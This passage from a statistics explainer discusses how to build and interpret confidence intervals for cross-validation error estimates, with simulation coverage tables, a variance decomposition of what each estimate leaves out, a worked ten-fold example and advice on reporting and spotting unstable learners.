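| Simulated, logistic regression, 33% best possible error | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
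| Simulated, sparse linear regression | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
| Corn or oats from radar images | 100 | 174 | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |

The nested intervals had miss rates closer to the intended 10% in most rows, but they still missed too often in the smallest samples. A single 80/20 split followed by retraining was not a safe alternative. For the 50 communities, its interval missed 34% of the time because it used only ten test examples.

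These experiments have few examples per feature. In ordinary least-squares regression with 20 features, naive intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 examples, or 20 per feature. The running example has more than 100 per feature, so its naive interval should do much better. Bates and colleagues expect naive intervals to improve with more examples per feature and with stronger regularisation, but the exact conditions are an open question.

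Nested cross-validation needed about 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation. These took about ten seconds for the example with 90 observations but would be impractical for a large neural network. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses the computing time for one family of models. It calls the result a prediction interval because F depends on the random training sample.

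### What each estimate leaves out

The third possible target is the learning curve at the reduced training size, μ(n(1−p)). Lei gives central limit theorems for both this target and S. The first-order variance of V-fold cross-validation around the learning curve is (A + B + 2C)/n, where A comes from testing, B from training and C from the link between the two. O'Connell and Speiser use this formula to work out what the existing estimates measure:

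| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Variance of the individual losses, as in the interval of Bayle and colleagues | A/n |
| Nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues | Squared error around F, not around the learning curve |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction for random splits | The full first-order variance, but only if 2(1−p)C = (2p−1)B |
| Spread between repeated V-fold runs | Split noise only |

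The missing terms B + 2C can be large. They made up 45% of the first-order variance in O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with a smoother and the Brier score, so a nominal 95% interval based on A alone would cover the learning-curve value only about 85% of the time.

The training terms vanish at first order if the model minimises the same smooth loss that the user reports, as when logistic regression is judged by its log-loss. The risk is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the fitted coefficients hardly changes it. This may not hold when logistic regression is judged by its 0–1 loss, because its decision boundary may not be the one with the fewest mistakes. But if the logistic model is correct, the boundary it approaches is also the best one for the 0–1 loss, and the training terms are probably small.

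Nadeau and Bengio's correction can be too small or too large. At p = 0.1, it is too small if 0.8B + 1.8C is positive. If C is zero, it leaves out nearly all of B, because it adjusts for overlapping test sets but does not adjust for differences between training sets.

Cai and colleagues bootstrap the whole procedure, which includes the first-order training terms but takes thousands of fits. O'Connell and Speiser leave developing estimators that need less computation for complex learners to future work.

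### The interval for ten folds

Suppose the ten folds of the running example have 11, 19, 14, 17, 12, 16, 20, 13, 18 and 15 mistakes. The spread of the fold errors gives a standard error of 0.0096. The 1,000 individual losses give

√(0.155 × 0.845/1,000) = 0.0114

The second figure is more reliable because it is calculated from more than ten numbers. The 95% interval of Bayle and colleagues is 0.155 ± 0.022, or 0.133 to 0.177.

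This is an interval for the average risk of ten classifiers trained on 900 examples each. It doesn't account for the bias from training on 90% of the data. For ten folds, that bias is 0.0006 on the fast learning curve and 0.003 on the slow one. The larger bias is about a quarter of the standard error and would lower the interval's coverage of the expected full-sample risk from 95% to about 94%. With two folds on the slow curve, the bias is 0.023, nearly twice the standard error, and the interval would cover the expected full-sample risk only about half the time.

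### What to report

A reader can interpret the interval only if the user also reports how the data were split and which risk the interval is for. For the running example, the report could contain:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 independent examples, 155 mistakes |
| Scheme | 10 folds, p = 0.1, training on 900 |
| Repetitions | One random partition |
| Target of the interval | Average risk of the ten fold classifiers |
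| Interval and method | 0.133 to 0.177 at 95%, from the variance of the individual losses |
| Bias | Not included; estimated at 0.001 to 0.003 for the retrained classifier |

With repeated cross-validation, n in the standard error formula is still 1,000. Five repetitions produce 5,000 losses, but using n = 5,000 would make the interval less than half as wide without any new examples.

### Two signs of trouble

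The first warning sign is an estimate that changes a lot when the user draws a new random partition. These made-up results come from five ten-fold runs on the same 1,000 examples:

| Learner | Five estimates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.155, 0.156, 0.154, 0.155, 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Erratic | 0.148, 0.163, 0.155, 0.141, 0.168 | 0.011 |

For the erratic learner, the choice of partition adds about as much uncertainty as the standard error of 0.0114. The user should average several runs and distrust the simple interval, because the learner may be too unstable for it. A steady estimate is weaker evidence of stability than a varying one is of instability. Leave-one-out, for example, has only one possible partition, so its estimate always looks steady, even when it is off by 1/2, as happens with the majority rule.

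The second sign is an estimate that is still falling as the training share rises. The expected estimates for the two made-up learning curves are:

| Folds | Training share | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.156 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.156 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.155 | 0.156 |

On the slow curve, the estimate falls by 0.0035 between five and ten folds. If the excess risk shrinks like 1/t, the remaining bias at ten folds is 0.8 times that drop, or 0.0028, close to the true value of 0.0030. Bates and colleagues use the same reasoning to correct the bias in their nested method. After ten-fold cross-validation, a rough version takes only five more fits, but users should average the drop over several partitions because chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.
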